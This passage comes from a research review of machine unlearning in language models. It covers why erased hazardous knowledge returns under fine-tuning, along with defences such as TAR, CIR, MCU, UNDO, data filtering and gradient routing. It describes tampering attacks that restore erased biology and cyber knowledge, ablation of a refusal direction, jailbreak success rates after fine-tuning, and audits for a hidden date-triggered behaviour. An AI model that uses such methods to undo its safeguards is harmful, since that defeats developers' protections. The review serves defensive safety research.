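In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, by contrast, the right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers and then to be outweighed close to the output. The neurons that outweighed it were already active on all kinds of text before unlearning. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with TAR.

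A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward layer. It computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that is 50 times more active adds 50 times as much of the same vector. If that vector lowers the scores of the words in all four options by about the same amount, their order stays the same. For example, lowering scores of 6 and 4 by 10 gives −4 and −6, and the first is still higher. That would explain why likelihood scoring still identifies the right answer in a model that no longer produces it.

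Late blocking is no surprise in NPO's case, since changing the last few layers is enough to satisfy its loss.

TAR also belongs to this group, which is more surprising because it resisted short fine-tuning far better than the other methods in the biology tests by Che and colleagues. If its biology models block answers in the same way, a model can keep its knowledge and still be hard to restore by fine-tuning. Such extreme activations would also be consistent with the models' poor writing.

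Neither mechanism is an ordinary refusal. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in six models trained to forget hazardous biology and found a clean one only in the model that used ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Ablating that direction cut the model's refusals from 98% to zero.

### Resetting a few dozen neurons

Each model in the neuron study has about 460,000 neurons. In several of these models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

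The piece copied from the original model into the edited one is unlikely to contain the missing knowledge. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), measured how many neurons must change to make a model get a single fact wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, the number was between 44 and 273. If one fact depends on that many neurons, a few dozen probably can't store a whole set of answers, though they could easily block one.

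The companion study also suggests what a missing fact looks like. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons that helped a model name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The remaining clues led it to a plausible wrong answer, whereas RMU produces gibberish.

Another example suggests why hazardous facts are hard to remove individually. Shone and Dunlap traced a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Deleting the neuron to damage the first answer would also damage the second.

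These repairs are useful for diagnosis but would make little sense as attacks, because both resetting neurons and the 2024 method of estimating RMU's vector require the original weights. Anyone who has those weights can run the original model.

### A small network with known causes

In a language model, researchers have to infer the path from stored knowledge to answer. Samanta and colleagues built a network small enough to follow every step. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input gives the strengths of 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder squeezes them into four numbers, h, and a decoder computes an output for each feature. For a feature called B, the output is

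max(0, u·h + b),

where u is a list of weights and b is the bias, a number added whatever the input.

The network has only four numbers to represent 16 features, so features have to share directions. In the main experiments, B and another feature, A, point in opposite directions along the same line. Removing B linearly with LEACE made it undetectable but more than doubled the error in rebuilding A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the decoder to suppress B's output left A's error unchanged and did not harm the other features.

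Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, which here means how reliably B's output ranks inputs containing B above inputs without it (0.5 is guessing). With the encoder fixed, the average AUROC across 100 models was 0.505 after silencing. Restoring only B's old bias, a single number, raised it to 0.815.

Recovery was incomplete. With the threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the repaired output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

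The repair works because B still raised u·h after silencing, but training had made the bias so negative that the sum of the two stayed below zero. Suppose B adds 0.5 and the bias is −0.6. The sum is −0.1 with B and −0.6 without it, so the output is zero either way. With a bias of zero, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so B is detectable again.

Making the output larger is not enough to restore the capability. Taking the absolute value of those two totals gives 0.1 with B and 0.6 without it, when the output should be higher with B. When Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value, AUROC fell to 0.159, much worse than guessing. A test using only inputs containing B would have registered the higher output as recovery.

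With a smooth output function instead of the cut-off at zero, silencing shrank B's typical output by about 95%, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. A much smaller output can still rank inputs as well as before, just as an unlearned model can give the right answer a tiny probability and still rank it first.

### Why training the other outputs can weaken a feature

The same repair failed when the encoder was free to change during silencing. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching models with a fixed encoder. The length of the vector that B adds to h had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023, so restoring the bias could recover almost nothing.

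The penalty on B's output is the most obvious possible cause. To test this, Samanta and colleagues took 30 models that they had silenced with a fixed encoder, let the encoder change, and continued training in three ways.

| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe for B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
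| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's vector almost to nothing, even with no loss on B's own output. B occurs independently of the other features, so whatever it adds to the four shared numbers is noise to the other 15 outputs. If v is B's vector, Samanta and colleagues show that under simplifying assumptions this noise increases the other outputs' error by an amount proportional to

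vᵀHv,

where H describes how strongly those outputs respond to each direction. Halving the length of v cuts the extra error to a quarter, so training keeps shrinking it. Any part of v that the other outputs don't respond to costs nothing and can stay.

By analogy, a retain loss might finish an erasure that the forget loss only began, but only for knowledge that interferes with the retained material. Much hazardous virology helps a model understand ordinary medicine, so the retain loss favours keeping it. Methods such as RMU also update only a few layers, and the layers before those stay fixed, like the encoder in the first experiment.

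Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models follow the same dynamics. Even in their own network, recovery was good partly because they had placed A and B on one line. In 30 models that had learned their own arrangement, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658.

### What probes can establish

In the models trained on the other outputs, a linear probe could not detect B, scoring 0.508, but a more flexible predictor built from decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before silencing. The remaining trace was faint, since adding a little random noise to the activations lowered the decision trees' score to 0.506. A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of predictor could not find the information at that layer with that much training data.

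A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used prompts to instruct models to avoid particular concepts. Linear probes could still detect the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.86, even though the models can keep them out of their replies. This is unsurprising if the prompt mentions the concept, and it doesn't show whether the concept influenced the model's reply.

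How much a probe can show about forgetting also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. A model that breaks down on cybersecurity text has to detect that text first, so a probe for the topic should succeed whether or not any facts survive. A probe for the right answers is more informative, but it can learn some knowledge from its own training labels. Testing it on unrelated questions, and on a reference model if there is one, helps separate what the probe learned from what was already in the model.

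Interventions such as removing the shared shift provide better evidence, because the model itself has to use the recovered information. But they can fail even when the information is still present. Restoring B's bias did nothing once the encoder had changed, although the decision trees could still find B.

Probes also need labelled examples, so they can't search for something nobody has thought of. Reading neurons doesn't require labels, and Shone and Dunlap tested whether it helps with hidden behaviours more generally. They had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 fine-tuned models three times each, without telling it what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. When it could also steer each model along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded in 61%, and adding neuron readings raised this to 75%.

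One of these models talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. However, the researchers knew what was in each model, which nobody would in a real audit, and Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits.

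## Can an edit to a finished model be made to survive retraining?

Several newer methods make erased material much harder to bring back by fine-tuning, though they often reduce the model's general ability or need a lot of computing. Each method is based on a different explanation of why erased material returns. The edited weights may be too close to the originals, or at a point where a small change undoes the edit. The edit may affect features so common that almost any training text repairs them. Or the mechanism behind the behaviour may still be in the network, so that retraining the outputs cannot remove it.

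### Staying too close to the original weights

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied relearning in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model will usually classify an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane correctly even if it wasn't trained on that photograph.

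A reference model trained without the 500 photographs classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including a version of circuit breakers, brought accuracy down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for ten passes through only the retained photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed at about 50% in the reference model. The unlearned models must therefore have kept what they had learned from those photographs.

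Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The methods that were easiest to reverse had generally moved them least. The researchers also tested models along the straight line between the original weights θ₀ and the edited weights θ₁:

(1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁, for t between 0 and 1.

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line to the reference model, but not along the line to an easily reversed model. Distance predicted resistance to retraining more reliably than this collapse did.

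They also tested the idea by deliberately increasing the model's distance from its original weights. One method adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retained photographs. The other rewards the model for that distance during training. Both made models much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods did, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

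Distance can't be the whole explanation, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights a long way, yet the network computes the same thing and would relearn just as fast. More likely, noise disrupts whatever stored the forgotten photographs, and training on the retained ones does little to rebuild it.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this further by repeatedly mixing the weights with new random ones. If each round kept 99% of the current values, 100 rounds would leave about 37% of the originals.

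Small weight changes also help explain why 4-bit rounding can undo unlearning in language models. But rounding did not bring back the forgotten photographs in these classifiers. Their level of forgetting held until they stopped working at about eight bits. Larger weight changes may therefore protect unlearning against fine-tuning even in models where it already survives rounding.

### Practising against simulated attacks

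Another explanation is that unlearning leaves the model at a fragile point, where a few training steps are enough to undo the edit. In that case, a developer could simulate those steps in advance and train the model to withstand them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, to do this. It starts with an ordinary unlearned model and repeats three steps:

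1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how uncertain the copy is about each next word of hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave the copy more uncertain.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ · E[L(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · retain loss(θ),

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack and L is low when that model is uncertain about hazardous text. Working out exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 training steps would be very expensive. TAR therefore computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

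The choice of L matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error, the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty instead eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout.

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology. RMU lowered this score to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to an average of 64.9%. TAR lowered the original score to 28.1%, and the average after the attacks was 35.2%.

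TAR's average result includes some serious failures. Six of the 26 attacks raised the biology score above 50%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, almost the original level. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained only small adapters, and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training. It did better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where no attack raised the score above 38%. Averaged across the three subjects, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points.

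TAR was less successful at protecting a behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to try to make refusals of harmful requests survive fine-tuning. After the fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around the refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

Later tests of TAR had mixed results. It held up best in the comparison by Che and colleagues described earlier, but the model trained with it wrote poorly. Siddiqui and colleagues found that adding TAR to the unlearned image classifiers did not make them more resistant. The neuron study suggested that TAR blocks answers near the output instead of removing the knowledge.

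### Looking for flatter ground

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) addresses the same fragility more cheaply. A solution is sharp if a tiny change in the weights greatly increases the loss. Suppose that moving the weights a distance d raises the forget loss by 50d² at one solution and by 0.5d² at another. A push of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the sharp solution but by only 0.005 at the flat one. SAM looks for flat solutions by minimising the worst loss within a small distance ρ:

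min over θ, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of forget loss(θ + ε).

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from. This trains the model against only one small change to the weights, whereas TAR simulates a whole attack.

Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied SAM to unlearning in 2025. In later tests, it did little when added to the usual methods. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining raised an NPO model's WMDP cybersecurity score to 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it. The biology score after retraining was 66.7% without SAM and 61.9% with it, still far above guessing. Lee and colleagues found that SAM's protection weakened considerably as they lengthened the attack to 500 steps. This fits its design, which protects a model only while its weights stay within a flat region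 of limited size.

### Leaving shared features alone

A third explanation is that an edit can change features the model also uses for other facts. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a small Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The same weight change affected the model's recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Much of the edit apparently damaged the model's general handling of such sentences. An attacker's training data contain similar sentences, so fine-tuning on them can repair the damage even if the data never mention Paris.

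Suppose one coordinate of an activation responds to any sentence about capitals, and two others respond to France and Spain. A sentence about France gives (10, 1, 0) and one about Spain gives (10, 0, 1). In a simple linear layer, an ordinary weight update on one sentence changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their activations. An update on the France sentence therefore has an effect of 101 on that sentence and 100 on the Spain sentence, and later training on Spain can undo nearly all of it. If we set the shared coordinate to zero before computing the update, the effects are 1 and 0.

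CIR does this with directions instead of single coordinates. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations, and the gradients at each layer's output, vary most. Before each update, it removes those directions and the average from both, then computes the weight change from what is left. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recomputed them after every pass through the data because the directions shift during training.

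Sondej and Yang also found that rising error on retained text is a warning sign that an edit won't last. Across 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning never raised the hazardous score above its level when that error had risen by 0.1%. Unlearning before that point survived, but later unlearning was usually reversible. This could explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much, since they allowed models to lose up to 5% of their retain-set accuracy. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and data.

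The result also depended on the loss they combined with CIR. With a loss that lowered only the score of the right answer's words, the model stopped producing the hazardous answers but could still pick them out in a multiple-choice test. A loss that disrupted the activations in the middle of the network removed both abilities.

CIR relies on the target being rarer than the features around it, which is reasonable for a specific fact about a virus. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that tendencies such as deception or power-seeking may use features that appear throughout the training text, in which case removing common directions would protect the tendency the developer wants to erase. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on related work, describes an early trial on a tendency to make threats. The method preserved ordinary language better than the baseline, but fine-tuning still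 brought the threats back.

### Editing the minor components

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues gave a more detailed account of why shared directions recover first. They ranked the directions of a model's activations on the forget set by variance, or how much the activations differ along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the highest variance, called the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these, but much less along the others, called minor components.

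Under simplifying assumptions, they derive a formula for the share of the change along direction k that T steps of relearning will undo:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a positive constant. If c·σ_k² is 0.05 for a dominant component, 100 steps undo 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, they undo only 5%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average direction and the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training has to work mostly through the minor components. A developer can combine MCU with CIR, because MCU changes the loss and CIR filters the weight updates.

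Xiao and colleagues applied Deeb and Roger's retraining test to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their results for WMDP cybersecurity. "MLP" stands for the MLP Breaking loss described earlier.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
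| MLP | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

Together, MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU kept most of the erased knowledge from returning and barely affected general knowledge. CIR seems to account for much of the improvement, since MCU made little difference without it. When added to CIR, SAM did slightly better than MCU on the cybersecurity test, but that test used only about 40 questions, so differences of a few points don't establish which method is best. MCU did better on biology (26.4% after relearning, compared with 31.4% for SAM) and on historical years.

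Other checks support the explanation. After relearning, the cybersecurity score was 31.6% when Xiao and colleagues had removed the dominant directions and 37.6% when they had removed the same number of random ones. Among models that had forgotten equally well before the attack, those with MCU still recovered less.

Part of the remaining recovery may come from some models learning to pick long answers rather than regaining knowledge. In their cybersecurity tests, Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which fine-tuning had helped, compared with 14% of the rest. The evidence is thin, since there were only 28 questions in total.

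### Rebuilding from damaged weights

The most drastic explanation is that any edit that starts from the trained weights leaves in place the mechanisms it was supposed to remove. That would explain why the trained model that Lee and colleagues matched to their oracle still relearned quickly. A network that started from random weights and was taught to copy the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

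This kind of copying is called distillation. A student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next word, usually on ordinary unlabelled text. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues found that the teacher can be an unlearned model, which developers can make in practice, instead of a perfect reference model. The teacher may still contain the erased knowledge, but the student has little opportunity to learn it if the teacher's outputs don't reveal it.

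Distilling into a completely new network costs nearly as much as training one. Their method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, reduces the cost by only partly destroying the old weights. It makes a student from the suppressed model:

student weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α·β × random weights.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount. The damaged student then learns to copy the suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on retained tasks. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more distillation. The amount of noise matters less, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the old weights.

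Lee and colleagues tested UNDO by trying to remove Korean from models with 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from models that had learned arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to retraining as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

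A student model resists relearning less when its teacher retains more of the erased ability. In the arithmetic test, the model edited with RMU could still solve 6.8% of the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for a model trained to be uncertain about them. The RMU model's student was less resistant to relearning than the other model's student, though more resistant than the RMU model itself.

The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues shrank all the weights of Gemma 2 2B by a quarter and distilled the unlearned model into them. This slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.9%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving MMLU performance. They suspect they used too little distillation, since the text they used for it amounted to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. If so, a company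 with more computing power and the original data could do better, but nobody has yet shown that the results from small models hold for large ones.

### Adding more locks, or changing the lookup

If unlearning installs one mechanism that suppresses all the forbidden material, relearning any part of that material may disable the mechanism for the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tries to create several mechanisms instead. It divides the forbidden material, called the forget set, into groups such as A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. An attacker who relearns C may remove the last mechanism, but the one that suppresses only A should remain.

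They tested this on Zephyr-7B with RMU. After fine-tuning on WMDP questions from C, the ordinary RMU model scored 43% on A, while the layered one scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve. But the protection worked in only one direction. Fine-tuning on A raised the score on C to 45% with ordinary RMU and to 50% with layering. An attacker with examples from all the groups could probably get around the protection.

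Layering also worked less well when the attacker fine-tuned on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. After relearning C, the layered model scored 36% on A, up from 26% with multiple-choice questions. Qian and colleagues add that the method needs careful tuning at every stage and becomes harder to scale as the number of groups grows.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) instead tries to edit the place where a model looks up a fact. It finds the parts of the network that connect a subject, such as an athlete, with facts about that subject, and fine-tunes only those parts to represent different facts. On sports facts and another set of factual statements, these edits resisted relearning and changes of question format better than edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. The result suggests that many edits fail because they change the parts that express a fact rather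 than the parts that retrieve it. But the tests covered simple associations, and a capability such as planning a cyberattack may not have a single lookup to change.

### How hard did the attackers try?

A weak test can make a defence look strong. In a demanding test, the attacker knows how the defence works, adapts to it and can carry out a long training run. None of the main tests fully met that standard.

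| Defence | Attack | Adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater weight distance | 10 passes through the retained photographs, with up to 100 forgotten ones added | No |
| TAR | 26 attacks, 500 steps by default | Partly |
| CIR | 100 passes through related hazardous facts | No |
| MCU | Up to 100 passes through related facts, plus an attack on its activations | Yes |
| UNDO | 500 steps at several learning rates on small models, and seven attacks on WMDP | No |
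| Layered unlearning | Fine-tuning on different combinations of groups, as questions or text | Partly |

When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their test, which made it tougher than most. They excluded attackers who could use a large share of the computing needed to train the original model, since such people could train their own model without safeguards. This limit is sensible, but 500 steps take far less computing than it allows.

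The adaptive test of MCU assumed that the attacker also had the original model and could train the edited model to reproduce the original's activations. This attack was hardly stronger than ordinary relearning. It raised the cybersecurity score to 28.7%, compared with 31.6% after ordinary relearning, and the biology score to 28.0%, compared with 26.4%.

The recovery formula by Xiao and colleagues also shows why the budget matters. In the earlier example, 100 steps undid 5% of the change along a minor component, but 10,000 steps would undo 99%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen in practice, because minor components hold details specific to individual texts, so training on other texts pushes them in conflicting directions. Their tests don't settle this, because the tests used a limited number of passes and a small set of facts.

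A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* argued that methods trained against simulated attacks are relatively weak against other attacks, and expected widespread random damage, as in UNDO, to be a better choice when a developer can't predict the attack. TAR's failures against unfamiliar fine-tuning methods support the first claim. The claim about random damage remains untested on large models, where Lee and colleagues had no reference model to show whether relearning was as slow as learning for the first time.

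## Is it better to keep the capability out during training?

Developers can avoid removing knowledge by never letting the model learn it. The simplest way is to filter the training data, deleting documents about the unwanted subject. A filter that caught everything would produce a reference model, but real filters miss some documents and delete harmless ones. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn everything but confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete later.

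### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning the kind of biology that WMDP covers. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra instructional and specialist text.

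Their full filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list of terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the documents searched contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier then selected which of the rest to delete. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

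The stronger version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, where it deleted 4.96%.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. That isn't much evidence of knowledge, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter tests. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second used likelihood scoring, so the model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the first test, though circuit breakers lowered the score slightly more, and they scored at chance on the second. Filtering did not appear to reduce overall ability outside biology.

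The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breakers but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores.

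O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when given a paper's abstract and a question about it. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

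O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. This did not convincingly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### How quickly can a model learn what it never knew?

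Even a model with no knowledge of a subject may learn it quickly. The time needed depends on how much it must learn and how much related knowledge it already has.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming has one sentence about food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. A token filter can replace just the medical words with a placeholder, so the model still trains on the rest.

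When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering. Its effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering therefore had a much smaller advantage over unlearning here than in *Deep Ignorance*.

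In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. They deleted the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the deleted text. For models with about a billion weights, the table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers it took to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

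| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The combined method's advantage grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, so by this measure an attacker could reverse even the best of these methods with relatively little training.

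The measure may make recovery look easier than it is. Medical papers have a distinctive style, and a model trained mainly on web pages could learn to predict them better without learning much medicine. In a longer attack, the model from the combined method caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting papers, but it still assigned a lower probability to correct answers to medical questions than the filtered model did.

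### How gradient routing works

A filter has to decide what to delete, and every unwanted document it misses can teach the whole network. Gradient routing was designed to limit that damage. In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, and a gradient then determines how to change each weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone but blocks some of the changes, depending on the text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it to remove knowledge in three steps:

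1. Add spare neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On text labelled as unwanted, block or reduce updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that the spare neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the spare neurons, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair any damage.

Suppose a prediction is the sum of two numbers, g from the general weights and m from the removable ones. Both start at zero, and the correct value for some fact is 10. On labelled text, training can change only m, so it might raise m to 8 and leave g at zero. Deleting the removable weights then returns the prediction to zero.

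Suppose the same fact also appears in unlabelled text, where training can change both numbers. The remaining error is only 2, and if the two numbers share the correction equally, g rises to 1 and m to 9. After m is deleted, the model predicts 1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled text and trained an ordinary model on the rest, the general weights would have learned the full 10.

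Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled examples create features in the removable region, and those features help with similar unlabelled examples. Training then puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

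A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deleting the region, the researchers repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two examples from the WMDP forget set. Its error on other text from that set was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens reduced the 0.18 only to 0.17, so the region had absorbed more than those words.

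In experiments on children's stories, gradient routing removed a topic better than filtering when some labels were missing, but it made the model worse at the remaining stories. The damage grew with the amount of text routed. When all the labels were present, filtering was harder to reverse than gradient routing.

### Tolerating wrong labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reduces that drawback and makes the separation stricter. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats text in three ways. Text clearly about the subject updates only the reserved weights. For some clearly harmless text, the model runs without those weights, so it learns to work after they are deleted. All other text trains the whole network normally.

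Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Larger models leaked less. In the largest, which had only 64 million weights, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

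They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they showed a trained model Spanish text without blocking any updates, the reserved weights still changed more, in relative terms, than the others.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They then fine-tuned it on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

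| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM resisted recovery seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than strict filtering. It preserved more of the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment than strict filtering did, while leaving the model worse at biology. Training needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Some of SGTM's resistance may reflect its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of the same general ability, the later stages of recovery looked alike.

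The filtered models in this test needed hundreds of times as many tokens to recover as those in *DETER*. One likely reason is that the unfiltered Wikipedia model was harder to match, because it had trained on many biology articles from the same encyclopedia. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on educational web pages but had to predict medical papers.

### Removable modules for four subjects

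Filtering gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory but not to the public has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which give one model a shared core and a removable module for each sensitive subject.

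When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. Letting the core learn from virology text more often improves the model's performance on virology but makes that capability harder to remove. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes takes part so that the core works equally well with or without it.

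The main experiment used 800-million-weight models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each subject. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained only on general text and four that each added one subject. GRAM closely matched all five using a fifth of the total training compute. It also resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well as they did, whereas the same attack mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training.

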